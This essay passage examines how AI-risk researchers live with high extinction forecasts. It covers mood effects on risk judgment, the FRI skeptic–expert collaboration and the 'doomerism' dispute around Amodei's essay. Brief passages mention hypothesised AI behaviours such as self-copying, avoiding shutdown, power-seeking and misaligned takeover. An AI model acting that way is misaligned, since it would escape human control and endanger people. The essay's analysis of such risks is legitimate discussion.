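Kaj Sotala, a reader of Yudkowsky's essay about staying calm, wasn't satisfied with advice on what to avoid. People whose sense of meaning depends on leaving a mark on a world that outlasts them may not know what a sane response would be once they expect that world to end. One reply, which the next commenter treated as Yudkowsky's own, offered a "base plan" of staying still and dying quietly, to be replaced as soon as anyone thought of a better one. It was meant as a minimum, since even that is better than going crazy. The next commenter asked Yudkowsky whether he was still working for a good outcome or had given up. He could have written an essay about staying calm in either case,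 so his other conduct is better evidence. A few months earlier, he and Soares had published a book urging the world to halt the development of superintelligence.

### MIRI changes its plan

MIRI, where both of them work, has abandoned its plans more than once. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He decided this assumption was completely wrong, and by about 2003 MIRI had turned to alignment. In 2017 it began a large program of engineering-heavy alignment research. Soares wrote in December 2020 that the program had largely failed, and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. They spent the next two years looking for something better, and "Death with Dignity" dates from that period.

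In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main work. It wanted major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better. If governments weren't ready for that, they could at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous projects later. MIRI continued some alignment research. One of its researchers publicly disagreed with the shift, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium and long term.

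MIRI's leaders thought it very unlikely that alignment research would succeed in time to prevent human extinction. They also saw a "glimmer of hope", because the public and politicians had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI's leaders had expected. At a US Senate forum, the majority leader had opened by asking the guests for their p(doom). MIRI's leaders still considered policy very unlikely to save humanity, but they chose it because every other plan they knew of seemed even less likely to work.

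MIRI's leaders were applying the triage that Coral recommended in Yudkowsky's dialogue. They still wanted the same outcome, but their hope in technical research had fallen and their hope in politics had risen a little, so they moved their effort accordingly. Anyone who looked only at the research program would have seen them give up on it. One reader of the announcement worried that others would take it that way, and that MIRI would fail in politics while putting people off technical research.

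### People who stopped

Everyone described above kept trying in some form. This may partly be a selection effect, since people who keep trying are the ones who give lectures and write guides. Someone who concludes that the cause is lost and leaves the field has little reason to announce it, so the public record probably underrepresents such people.

Some partial withdrawals are public, such as Yudkowsky's easing off in 2022. Mills mentions other researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work, though leaving a company isn't the same as dropping the cause. The reader who compared Bloom's approach to a disorder had limited the subject's place in their life. They listed the things they care about as job, family and doom, in that order, and decided against working out which mattered most and doing only that, which they found helpful every day. Plenty of people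 care about a problem without making it their life's work, though Bloom might think this reader was avoiding it.

Another reader of Bloom's guide came closer to saying the cause was lost. About a year earlier, illness and AI news together had made them feel for the first time that they were going to die soon, and they had panic attacks for months. They put the chance of extinction above 99% if AI research continues as usual. They thought the world had been heading this way since at least 2010, and that it would have made little difference if, for example, nobody had founded OpenAI. In their view, governments struggle even with disasters they have already seen, markets reward faster progress, and voters have never experienced an extinction. They could imagine only one remedy, a worldwide ban on AI research and on increases in computing power, enforced by threats of nuclear war, and they doubted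 that even this would work.

That is very near to fatalism. Others in the thread disagreed. One shared the general worry but thought it crazy to be so sure that even fifty more years couldn't change the result. Bloom replied that he had been more hopeful when he expected more time, and that his estimate would be lower if humanity had fifty years. The commenter never mentioned having worked on AI safety, so we can't count them as someone who quit. We also can't attribute the panic attacks to the forecast alone, since the illness came at the same time.

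Bloom's case shows that a high estimate, strong distress and continued effort can coexist in one person, but these cases can't show how often that happens. To find out, someone would need to record the estimates and moods of everyone who enters the field in a given year, then follow up with all of them ten years later, including those who had left. If the people with the highest estimates had quit far more often than the rest, Bloom and Yudkowsky would look like exceptions. Even then, some would have left for reasons such as money, family or a better idea about where they could help.

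### What their conduct can show

Wilkins thinks Christiano's conduct undermines his stated beliefs. He asks why researchers who believe their company's products could wipe out humanity don't spend every waking hour ripping the wires out of the walls. One answer is that sabotaging OpenAI would leave every other company running and could put Christiano in jail, where he could hardly advise anyone. Christiano expects to reduce the risk more by serving on the board. Coxon's decision suggests less hope about what insiders can achieve, but Coxon and Christiano could disagree about that and still agree about the danger.

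Wilkins's point is stronger as a claim about evidence. People who put the risk at 1% would also accept a seat on OpenAI's board for the influence and prestige, or a research job at Anthropic for the pay, so holding either position is weak evidence of a high estimate or strong resolve. Coxon's departure is more informative because it cost him money. Skeptics suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem all-powerful, but Coxon pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he meant what he said about the race, but it doesn't show whether he puts the risk at 10% or 60%.

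Soares is a rare example of someone acting on a forecast in private life. He told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he wasn't saving for retirement because he didn't expect the world to be around. That same year he was campaigning for a halt to superintelligence. Both choices can reasonably follow from the same estimate. Suppose he gave himself a 5% chance of reaching an ordinary old age. Money in his retirement account would then have only a 5% chance of ever being useful to him, but campaigning might raise his chance of reaching old age. Many people who never think about AI don't save either, so his lack of savings suggests he is acting on his forecast only when combined with the reason he gave.

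Bloom recalls Yudkowsky claiming that most people can't work hard on a plan unless, at gut level, they give it at least a 70% chance of success. He fears that some colleagues who say survival has a 3% chance are acting on a much higher, unstated figure. If so, their persistence would be weak evidence that people can keep working when success feels unlikely, because it wouldn't feel unlikely to them. Bloom isn't sure that this happens, and he is relying on his memory of an offhand remark by Yudkowsky. He also suggests that someone who gives survival a 3% chance might still have a 70% chance of adding a little dignity, in Yudkowsky's sense, and so could work hard towards that goal.

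Conduct is an even poorer guide to private feelings. Someone watching Bloom and Yudkowsky work wouldn't learn that Bloom cries about the future he expected to have, which others know only because he chose to write about it. They also couldn't tell from Yudkowsky's composure how much he suffers, because he has chosen not to make a show of his feelings.

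## Do gloomy moods produce gloomy estimates?

Bloom describes his grief as a response to his forecast. A skeptic might suspect that some people instead give high estimates because they already feel hopeless. Their estimates would then be better evidence about their mood than about AI.

Mood can shift judgments of risk. In 1983 the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had students read short newspaper-style stories and then estimate how often people die of various causes. Students who had read about a tragic death gave higher estimates than students who hadn't, and a happy story lowered estimates by a similar amount. The tragic stories raised estimates for unrelated dangers about as much as for dangers like the one in the story, though Johnson and Tversky had expected the effect to be mainly on similar dangers. If mood works this way, sadness from any cause could raise a researcher's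 p(doom).

### Fear and anger

In later experiments, reported in *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), Lerner and Keltner found that two unpleasant emotions had opposite effects. Fearful people gave pessimistic estimates and avoided gambles, while angry people gave optimistic estimates, closer to those of happy people, and took gambles. The pattern held whether people were prone to an emotion or the experimenters had induced it. Their explanation is that fear involves feeling uncertain and powerless, anger involves feeling certain and in control, and people carry these feelings over into judgments about other things.

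*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* reports a similar result from a representative sample of 973 Americans after the attacks of September 11. Fear raised their estimates of risk and made them plan more precautions, while anger did the opposite. Men gave less pessimistic estimates than women, and differences in emotion explained 60 to 80% of that gap. By this theory, someone who is furious with AI companies should give a lower estimate than someone who is frightened of them, so anyone who attributes pessimism to emotion needs to say which emotion.

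But a recent replication only partly supported the theory. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, measured how prone 780 American online workers were to each emotion and asked them to rate their chances of experiencing 23 events, such as having a heart attack or getting a good new job. Across all the events, the old pattern held, with fearful people more pessimistic and angry people more optimistic once the analysis controlled for the other emotions. For bad events alone, angry people were more pessimistic too. The result for bad events is more relevant to AI catastrophe, and it seems closer to the simple idea that unpleasant feelings go with unpleasant predictions.

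Lu and colleagues also measured hope, which Lerner and Keltner had not. More hopeful people expected more good things to happen to them. But after controlling for fear, anger and happiness, the study found no detectable link between hope and how likely people rated bad events. So a person could be unusually hopeful and still rate disasters as likely as anyone else does.

The replication can't show that emotions caused the predictions, because it left out the experiment in which Lerner and Keltner induced emotions. Fear may instead result from actual risk. For example, someone with a weak heart may be fearful because a heart attack really is likely.

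Even if the whole association were causal, it would be too small to explain the highest estimates of AI risk. The correlation between fear and pessimism about bad events was 0.36, which means that people one standard deviation more fearful than average were, on average, 0.36 standard deviations more pessimistic. Suppose the same were true of the AI safety leaders who answered the February 2026 survey. If their log odds follow a bell curve, the spread of their answers implies a standard deviation of about 1.35 in natural log units. Someone one standard deviation more fearful would then multiply the odds of catastrophe by

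e^(0.36 × 1.35) ≈ 1.6

which takes their median estimate of 25% to about 35%. Getting from 25% to 95% in this way would take someone more than eight standard deviations more fearful than average, and there are no such people. This is a rough calculation that borrows a figure from questions about car theft and tooth decay, and fear might have a much stronger effect on some individuals. Still, it suggests that mood could explain ten points of disagreement more easily than seventy.

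### Are depressed people more realistic?

A pessimist might reply that gloomy people see more clearly, an idea psychologists call depressive realism. It comes from a 1979 experiment in which students pressed a button and judged how much control they had over a green light. Depressed students were better at noticing when they had no control, while the others tended to think they had some.

Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic* describes a 2022 attempt to repeat the original experiment with 246 online workers and 134 students. In each of 40 rounds, participants chose whether to press a button and then saw either a lightbulb or a black box. The button had some effect on the light for some participants. For the rest, the light came on in a quarter or three-quarters of the rounds whatever they did. Among the online workers, those who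 were more depressed overestimated their control, the opposite of the original finding, although the researchers suspected that anxiety might be responsible. Depression made little difference among the students.

Analyses that combine many studies point to a very small link between depression and accuracy, in one direction or the other. An earlier analysis of 75 studies found that depressed people were slightly more realistic than others, though both groups were too positive on average. *Depression and accuracy of judgment* (Yeung, Lam and Chan, 2026) combined 130 articles covering 33,043 people and found that depressed people were slightly less accurate, by 0.09 standard deviations. If accuracy follows a bell curve, a random depressed person would be less accurate than a random person without depression about 52 or 53% of the time.

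Yeung and colleagues found that depressed people were more likely to be realistic when a task was analytically complex, concerned their own situation, or involved judging control. Distortion was more likely when the task was simple, concerned something other than themselves, or involved ambiguous social information, and also when the depression was severe. Forecasting AI catastrophe is complex, which makes realism more likely, but it is mostly about other people and institutions, whose intentions are often ambiguous, and this makes distortion more likely. These findings give no good reason to trust a forecast more because the forecaster is depressed, and only a weak reason to trust it less.

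*Biased belief priors versus biased belief updating* compared participants' expectations of being picked as teammates with how often others actually picked them. Participants with more symptoms specific to depression started with lower expectations, and their actual popularity didn't explain this. But popularity and starting expectations had almost no correlation (0.06) across all participants, so the confident participants hadn't known how popular they were either.

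### Pressures in both directions

In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Bloom writes that predicting doom can make a person depressed and that depression makes all predictions darker. If both are true, each gloomy forecast could make the next one gloomier. He takes this risk to his own judgment seriously and advises trying hard to stay calibrated, whether depressed or not.

He also feels a less obvious temptation to raise his p(doom), because uncertainty is hard to live with and he wants to feel that he knows how things are. Bad news also hurts less when someone is already certain of the worst than when they had been holding out hope. In this case, a high estimate is more comfortable than waiting to find out. Someone who has settled on 99% and stopped agonizing might look admirably calm, and a friend who was checking only for signs of misery would miss the problem.

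Another argument is that alignment researchers spend their days confused and frustrated, and may take this as a sign that the problem is hopeless. But research at the edge of knowledge usually feels like that, even shortly before a breakthrough. Wilbur Wright thought that powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother flew two years later. If researchers would feel equally stuck whether a solution was two years away or fifty, then feeling stuck is not evidence of how far away it is.

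This is a fair warning against relying on the feeling, but researchers also know why they are stuck. If ten methods have failed for the same underlying reason, that is evidence about the eleventh, whatever mood the researchers were in. The Wright example was also chosen in hindsight because it succeeded, and plenty of other frustrated inventors were working on perpetual motion, which is impossible.

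People have just as many reasons to settle on a low estimate. The most obvious is comfort. Bloom thinks that humanity is in danger largely because too many people believe whatever is pleasant and convenient, and a parent who concludes that AI will probably turn out fine can go back to planning for their child's adolescence. Money can also favor a low estimate. An engineer at an AI company who came to put the risk at 50% might feel obliged to give up a large salary, valuable shares and a career they had spent ten years building, so they would have a strong incentive to find a flaw in the argument first. Coxon left his job before his shares vested, but probably not everyone who might have reached his conclusion would be as willing to give up the money.

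Income can also favor high estimates. Someone employed to prevent an AI catastrophe might need another job if they decided the risk was 0.1%. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum added that if worried researchers are right, they may be among the most important people in history, which is hard to give up. The commenter thought professional forecasters had much less to lose by changing their minds, but granted that forecasters might have their own biases.

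### What the cause of a belief can show

Suppose the skeptic is right that the researcher at dinner says 95% mainly because she is depressed. The risk could still be high, because a forecast made for bad reasons can be correct. To find out how big the risk is, her friend has to look at the evidence about AI.

But he can reasonably give her number less weight if the number is all he has. Suppose he starts by giving a 20% chance that the danger is severe. When she is well, she would say "95%" with 60% probability if the danger were severe and with 10% probability if it weren't. Hearing it should therefore multiply his odds by six, from 1:4 to 6:4, which is 60%. When she is depressed, she would say "95%" in either case, so he would learn nothing. If he can't tell which state she is in and thinks the two equally likely, the multiplier is

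(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.80 / 0.55 ≈ 1.45

and he should move only from 20% to about 27%. He hasn't found any evidence that the danger is small. He has just lost most of his reason to rely on her.

If a forecaster explains her estimate to a friend, her mood matters much less, because he can check the explanation. A proof can be judged without knowing the mathematician's mood. A forecast can't be checked as fully as a proof, even when it comes with an explanation, since the forecaster's mood could have affected which arguments she noticed and how long she spent looking for objections. The friend can partly correct for this by looking for objections himself or by asking someone who disagrees with her.

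### When skeptics and worried forecasters compared notes

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023, in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. Nine of the eleven "skeptics" were superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments), and all eleven "concerned" participants were experts in the subject. Both groups read, wrote forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

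Both groups' estimates barely changed. The skeptics' median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants didn't attribute even these changes to the project's arguments. Each group could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main reason they still disagreed.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Even learning that answer would narrow the 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 points on average.

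General gloominess alone doesn't seem to explain the concerned group's higher estimates of AI risk, because they were not much gloomier than the skeptics on other questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including a collapse in population or well-being, the skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Many skeptics found their own estimates worryingly high.

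The two groups disagreed mostly about how fast change will come and how the world works. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. One reader suggested that they had to rely on such arguments, because anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to explain why the past is a poor guide. Another answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them.

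This counts against a simple explanation based on mood, but it doesn't rule mood out, since a frightened person may well find a frightening argument more convincing. The institute said that motives and hard-to-articulate worldviews might have shaped people's beliefs. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds, which might be sensible deference to people they trust or might be conformity. The organizers also noticed that the skeptics met more deadlines and answered more email, and they wanted to study whether personality affects forecasts. Those differences are weak evidence that it does, because each side had only eleven people, chosen because they disagreed.

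*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is the journal version of the same exercise. The institute's larger tournament in 2022 had also left experts and superforecasters in disagreement. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had badly underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to the benchmark results that AI systems went on to achieve. This weakens the case for deferring to the superforecasters on AI. It also fits poorly with the idea that dread inflated the experts' expectations of AI, since those expectations were too low. The experts could still have been too gloomy about what such systems would do to us, which the benchmarks don't measure.

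### A direct test

None of these studies measured the moods of people who forecast AI catastrophe and then checked whether changing the mood changed the forecast. Johnson and Tversky's method would be a simple place to start. Researchers could randomly assign AI experts to read either a sad story unrelated to AI or a dull one, then ask them for the probability of the same catastrophe by the same date. They would need about 800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations. A sample that size is feasible, since more people than that answered the extinction question in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Polling only safety leaders wouldn't work, because far too few of them answered the February 2026 survey.

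The effect of a sad story fades quickly, however, and months of depression may work differently. Researchers could run a better test by recruiting people in the field who had sought treatment for depression and randomly assigning them to start treatment at once or after an ordinary wait. Both groups would give estimates on the same dates, so that news about AI affected them equally. If estimates fell further in the group treated first, depression had probably been raising them. Researchers could also check whether income influences estimates by collecting them before and after people join or leave AI companies and safety organizations, though these people may have changed their minds before changing jobs.

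The treatment study should also include questions that resolve within a few months, such as whether a named company will release a model by June. Suppose someone's p(doom) fell from 60% to 40% as they recovered. Depression might have made the first estimate too high, or feeling better might have made the second too low. Comparing their accuracy on the short-term questions before and after recovery would give some idea of which estimate to trust.

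## Why do listeners hear despair in a probability?

When the researcher at dinner says "Probably we fail," her friend reasonably wonders why she put it that way and what someone who believed it would do next. Psychologists have found that people often learn something true from a speaker's choice of words, but the same habits can lead a listener to infer despair from a high estimate when the speaker doesn't feel it. The experiments used dice, water, medicine and money, not forecasts of AI catastrophe, so applying their findings to the researcher and her friend is an inference.

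### What a choice of words gives away

If the disaster is extinction, "a 90% chance of disaster" and "a 10% chance of survival" state the same fact, but they sound different. In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie argue that listeners are right to treat such descriptions differently. A speaker doesn't choose between them at random, so her choice reveals something about what she believes and what she is using as a comparison.

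In 2006, Sher and McKenzie had people roll a secretly weighted die six times and describe the result. Some dice had one black side and five white ones, and others had five black sides and one white. When black and white came up three times each, 83% of the people whose die had one black side reported how often it came up black, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. Three blacks is a lot for a mostly white die but not for a mostly black one. People tended to mention whichever color had come up more often than their reference point, the level they expected or started from.

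Listeners pick up on this. In another experiment, participants had one full glass and one empty one. They were asked to pour water from one into the other and then set down either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". They were more likely to choose the glass that had started full when asked for a half-empty one. Their answers to later questions showed that they hadn't realized what the experiment was about.

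By the same logic, "a 90% chance of disaster" suggests that disaster is likelier than some reference point, which for most listeners is probably close to zero. That is bad news, and people who deliver bad news often feel bad about it. "A 10% chance of survival" suggests that survival is likelier than the speaker once thought. A researcher who put humanity's chance at 2% last year and puts it at 10% now might well phrase it that way. If she says "only 10%", she implies a reference point above 10%, and the phrase no longer suggests good news.

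Wording can reveal a preference too. Sher and McKenzie asked people about two programs for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One program would certainly save 200 people and let 400 die. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Participants chose the program they preferred and then described both for an imaginary committee. Of those who preferred the certain program, 81% described it by the number of people it would save, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. Suppose a committee member starts out thinking that a speaker is equally likely to prefer either program. If the speaker describes the certain program by lives saved, the chance that he prefers it is

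0.81 / (0.81 + 0.48) ≈ 63%

If he describes it in terms of deaths, the chance is 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.52), or about 27%. The committee member has learned something from one word but is still far from knowing what the speaker wants.

The friend might similarly take "90% doom" as a sign that the researcher is focusing on the doom, which on Chignell's focus theory would suggest that she lacks hope. That inference goes well beyond what Sher and McKenzie tested, and it makes no sense if somebody else chose the words. In *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, the podcast host Liron Shapira asked Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at MIRI, the question he asks every guest: "What's your P(Doom)?" Stewart put the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at 60–90%, and added that most of his optimism came from the possibility that people won't build it with current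 methods. When Shapira pressed him for one number, on a slightly different definition, he said 75%. If Shapira had asked for the chance that things go well, Stewart would presumably have said 25%, and listeners would have learned just as little about his mood.

### Words that point toward an outcome or away from it

*The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions* (Teigen and Brun, 1999) showed that two phrases can express about the same probability and still lead people toward opposite decisions. Participants read about Marianne, a patient considering a new and controversial treatment for migraine. Nearly all of those told there was "some possibility" it would help said they would advise her to try it, compared with only a third of those told it was "quite uncertain" it would help. Both phrases correspond to a chance of roughly 30–35%. Among participants given a number instead, 58%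 recommended the treatment.

Asking people to finish a sentence can show which outcome a phrase makes them think about. They complete "she has a chance of winning, because" with a tennis player's strengths, and "it is uncertain that she will win, because" with her opponent's. Numbers are more ambiguous. Given a 30% chance of success, people offered reasons for success about half the time. When the outcome was bad, they mostly explained why it would happen, even at probabilities below 30%. So someone who hears "a 20% chance of catastrophe" may think mainly about how the catastrophe would happen, even though the speaker expects to avoid it.

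The friend can also hear advice that the researcher never gave. "There's some possibility that we'll solve alignment" sounds like a reason to work on it, and "it's quite uncertain that we'll solve alignment" like a reason not to bother. In four experiments with a fictional financial expert, participants inferred recommendations from the wording of a forecast, and those recommendations helped explain their decisions. Participants also interpreted words more pessimistically than equivalent numbers when probabilities were low. A researcher who calls survival "unlikely" may therefore sound gloomier than one who gives it a 20% chance.

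Direction can also reflect a change in the speaker's estimate. Marie Juanchich and her colleagues found in 2010 that people tend to call an outcome "probable" if its chance has risen from 30% to 60%, and "not certain" if it has fallen from 90% to 60%. Two researchers with the same p(doom) might describe it in opposite ways because one has become more hopeful over the past year and the other less. Noticing this would help the friend, since a recent disappointment is probably a better reason to worry about someone than a high estimate she has held for a decade.

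*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. Participants thought there was less scientific agreement behind an outcome described as "unlikely" than behind one described as having "a small probability", though the two phrases meant the same chance. If this holds for AI, saying "we're unlikely to survive" might make a forecast sound more disputed as well as more hopeless.

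### Bad outcomes and tactful speakers

People read a higher probability into a phrase when it describes the chance of something terrible, as the psychologists Adam Harris and Adam Corner showed in 2011. One explanation is that listeners allow for tact. A doctor may tell a patient that a tumor is "possibly" malignant when she thinks it probably is, and save "probably" for cases where she is almost sure. Patients often notice this and adjust for it.

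Few outcomes are worse than human extinction, so a listener who assumes that people soften bad news might hear "likely" as "almost certain". But the speaker may not be softening anything. Yudkowsky had stopped softening his forecasts by 2022, and other pessimists also take pride in being blunt. Giving a number should reduce the problem because it leaves less to interpret, though the listener may still suspect that the speaker's real estimate is higher.

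Even the word "risk" causes trouble. One health authority suggested calling any medical risk above 1% "high", but students and doctors took "high risk" to mean something like 40–50%. When Christiano told his audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, his most recent overall figure for a similar event was 15%. Anyone who understood "high" as the doctors did would have roughly tripled it. (His coin flip was only for development at top speed.)

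### The belief that optimism works

The friend may think that nobody can put their heart into something they expect to fail at. Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015) studied a belief behind this in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*. In their first experiments, people recommended more optimism for someone carrying out a decision than for someone still making it. The researchers also found that people expected optimism to improve results more when a person had a lot of influence over the outcome than when they had little.

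The next experiments tested whether optimism helps. Human Resources Online reports that before a math test, Tenney told some participants they would do very well. They became more optimistic but scored no better than the others. Another task was to find Waldo, a cartoon character hidden in crowded pictures. Overall, optimism made participants more persistent but improved their performance less than people expected. The Psychologist, a British Psychological Society magazine, describes a further test in which people predicted performance from several cues. They gave most of the cues about the right weight but gave optimism far too much.

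Optimism can predict a high test score without causing it, because good students have good reason to be confident. But it is easy to mistake optimism for the cause. Tenney and colleagues note that confident students do better on tests and that winning athletes often credit their confidence.

When the researcher estimates the risk, she is trying to be accurate, like someone who is still making a decision. Her friend sees a person who committed to the work years ago, and he may expect the confidence he would want from a runner at the starting line, so her 95% sounds to him like weak commitment. If he overestimates how much optimism improves performance, he will also overestimate how much its absence hurts her work. He has a better case about persistence, which matters a great deal for a problem that may take decades. Optimism did increase persistence, but the task was looking for Waldo, which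 is a poor test of whether someone will stay in a career.

This expectation may affect people in charge the most. Tenney told the David Eccles School of Business, where she works, that people will expect and value a leader's optimism regardless of how much it helps. The head of a safety organization who announces that the organization will probably fail can therefore expect a worse reception than a junior researcher who says so in casual conversation.

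A forecast can also sound like a pledge. Simmons and Massey (2012) point out that when people predict something they can control, such as when they will finish a project, they may be setting themselves a goal. They may also pretend to be more optimistic than they are because they think it will motivate them. Someone used to such forecasts will hear "I'll finish by June" as partly a promise to try, and "I probably won't finish by June" as a sign that the speaker has stopped trying. But humanity's survival isn't up to the researcher, so her 95% is much closer to a weather forecast, which nobody takes as a sign of giving up.

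### When calm counts against the speaker

The opposite mistake is to decide that someone can't really believe a grim forecast because she seems calm or has just bought a house.

The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) makes a respectable argument for this in *The missing moods*. He says that some views ought to produce certain emotions, and that people who hold such a view but never show those emotions probably haven't thought it through. In a post on Econlib, an economics website, he gives the example of fossil fuels. A reasonable person convinced that they were a major danger would feel sad that such a valuable resource had terrible side effects, and grateful for what it had done for us. If an activist shows only glee at the oil companies' troubles, Caplan's argument gives us some reason to doubt their judgment.

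Shapira used the phrase "missing mood" about *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei wrote that AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields might be only one or two years away. Shapira thought anyone who believed this should sound much more frightened, and took the essay's tone to mean that Amodei didn't see a significant chance of everyone being killed.

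Shapira could have learned more from what Amodei wrote about the odds. Amodei considers AI misalignment a real risk but denies that it is inevitable, or even probable, from first principles. He thinks humanity's odds are good if people act decisively and carefully. Shapira puts his own p(doom) at about 50%, so he is probably right that Amodei is the less pessimistic of the two, but the tone adds little to those statements. The mood is also not entirely missing, since Amodei writes that the coming years will be "impossibly hard" and that "We have no time to lose."

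Later in the same conversation, Shapira defended MIRI's circle against the charge of being religious by calling them the "most calm, rational, intelligent people" one could find. So he counted calm in MIRI's favor and against Amodei. He seems to have interpreted their calm according to what he thought of their opinions.

Listeners also sometimes take Caplan's argument further than he does. He treats a missing emotion as a sign of poor thinking, not of insincerity, and he accepts that different emotions suit different settings. Critics of the idea replied that a person who shows no sorrow about a harm may not believe the harm is real. That can't explain the researcher's lack of visible sorrow, because she agrees that extinction would be terrible. But she may have reached her estimate ten years ago and done most of her crying then, or, like Yudkowsky, she may avoid public drama because she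 thinks it does no good.

Another post on Econlib recommends nearly the opposite rule, the "Mellow Heuristic". Under this rule, people with little direct evidence about a dispute should assume that the less emotional side is right, because emotion interferes with clear thinking and people with good evidence usually present it first. A pessimist can't satisfy listeners who apply both rules, because they will doubt her judgment if she weeps and her sincerity if she doesn't. Both rules are for people who lack better evidence, and the friend at dinner can just ask her for her reasons.

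Ordinary life plans are weak evidence for a similar reason. Suppose 70% of people who sincerely put the risk at 50% save for retirement, and 80% of people who only claim to believe it do so. A skeptic who starts at even odds that the researcher is sincere, and then finds out about her pension, should lower his estimate to

0.70 / (0.70 + 0.80) ≈ 47%

These figures are invented, but the real figures are probably close together too, because saving makes sense for both groups. At a 50% risk, she still has a fair chance of growing old, and she doesn't want to be poor when she does. Bloom is bringing up a daughter, and it is clear from his guide that he means what he says.

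A person who sounds desperate may have more hope than one who sounds calm, in Stewart and Shapira's view. Stewart told Shapira that he would "just be relaxing" if he thought doom was inevitable, because there would be no point in doing anything about it. Shapira agreed, and said that people like them were screaming because they still believed there was an off button.

### The quarrel over "doomerism"

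Stewart was annoyed because Amodei had warned readers to avoid "doomerism" and had defined it partly as the belief that doom is inevitable, which Amodei calls "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". Amodei also uses the word more broadly for quasi-religious thinking about AI risk. Neither definition fits someone who calmly puts the probability of extinction at 80% and works to prevent it.

The first kind of doomerism is fatalism, the belief that effort can't reduce the risk. This belief could be both false and self-fulfilling. If effort can reduce the risk, the fatalist is wrong, but he makes the catastrophe more likely if he persuades everyone else to stop trying. His belief would be true and do no harm if effort made no difference. Experiments are needed to find out whether grim forecasts actually make people give up.

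Amodei objects to quasi-religious thinking about AI risk mainly because it backfired. He thinks that many people have analyzed the risk soberly for years, but that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent when public concern peaked in 2023 and 2024, often through sensational social media accounts. They used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He believes that this made a backlash inevitable and left the issue polarized and gridlocked. By 2026, he writes, AI's opportunities were driving many political decisions, although the world was considerably closer to real danger than in 2023. He considers enthusiasts' prophecies of salvation just as unhelpful.

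Some pessimists argue that training an AI on many different goals will teach it to seek power, since power helps with almost any goal, and that it will end up destroying or disempowering humanity. Amodei also objects on technical grounds, because he thinks they mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof. After more than a decade of working with AI systems, he distrusts neat stories about how they will behave. But he worries that some of their unpredictable behavior could be persistent and destructive, and he thinks this could threaten humanity even if none of those stories is right.

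Amodei attributes the claim that power-seeking is inevitable to "many who adopt the doomerism I described above". Here "doomerism" begins to cover a view about how AI training works, which a person can hold without fatalism or religious fervor. She might be sure that superintelligence built with today's methods would seize power, but still expect governments to stop anyone from building it.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected to this blurring. He agrees with Amodei that AI poses massive risks and that some people who call the risk very high are unreasonable and sensationalist. But he thinks it is reasonable to believe that the risk is very high, and his own estimate of the chance of a misaligned AI takeover is about 40%. He points out that Amodei wouldn't want to be grouped with everyone who argues that the risk is low. Greenblatt wished Amodei had answered the best arguments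 for a high estimate, which some employees on Anthropic's own alignment team accept.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is angrier in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He calls "doomerism" a slur, or at least an ad hominem attack, and thinks "quasi-religious" serves to lower the status of anyone much more worried than Amodei. He adds that the future is bound to sound like science fiction if people are building powerful AI, and that Amodei opened his own essay with a scene from *Contact*, a film about a message from aliens.

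Mowshowitz also explains the backlash differently. He blames mainly a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests and, to a lesser extent, the passage of time, because people start to think the warnings were overblown when no catastrophe has happened yet. He accepts that worried people made mistakes, such as an open letter calling for a pause and proposed laws that would have covered AI systems that were too small, but he thinks they have been extraordinarily restrained overall. Neither he nor Amodei provides data on what caused the backlash, and both could be partly right. It would help to know whether people who saw the most apocalyptic posts turned against AI regulation more than similar people who didn't.

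Stewart also complained that Amodei never names the doomers he has in mind, so nobody can answer him. Stewart accepts that telling people doom is inevitable and nothing can be done would be counterproductive, but denies that people are saying this. He is right about MIRI, but the commenter on Bloom's guide who expected even a worldwide ban to fail came very close to saying it.

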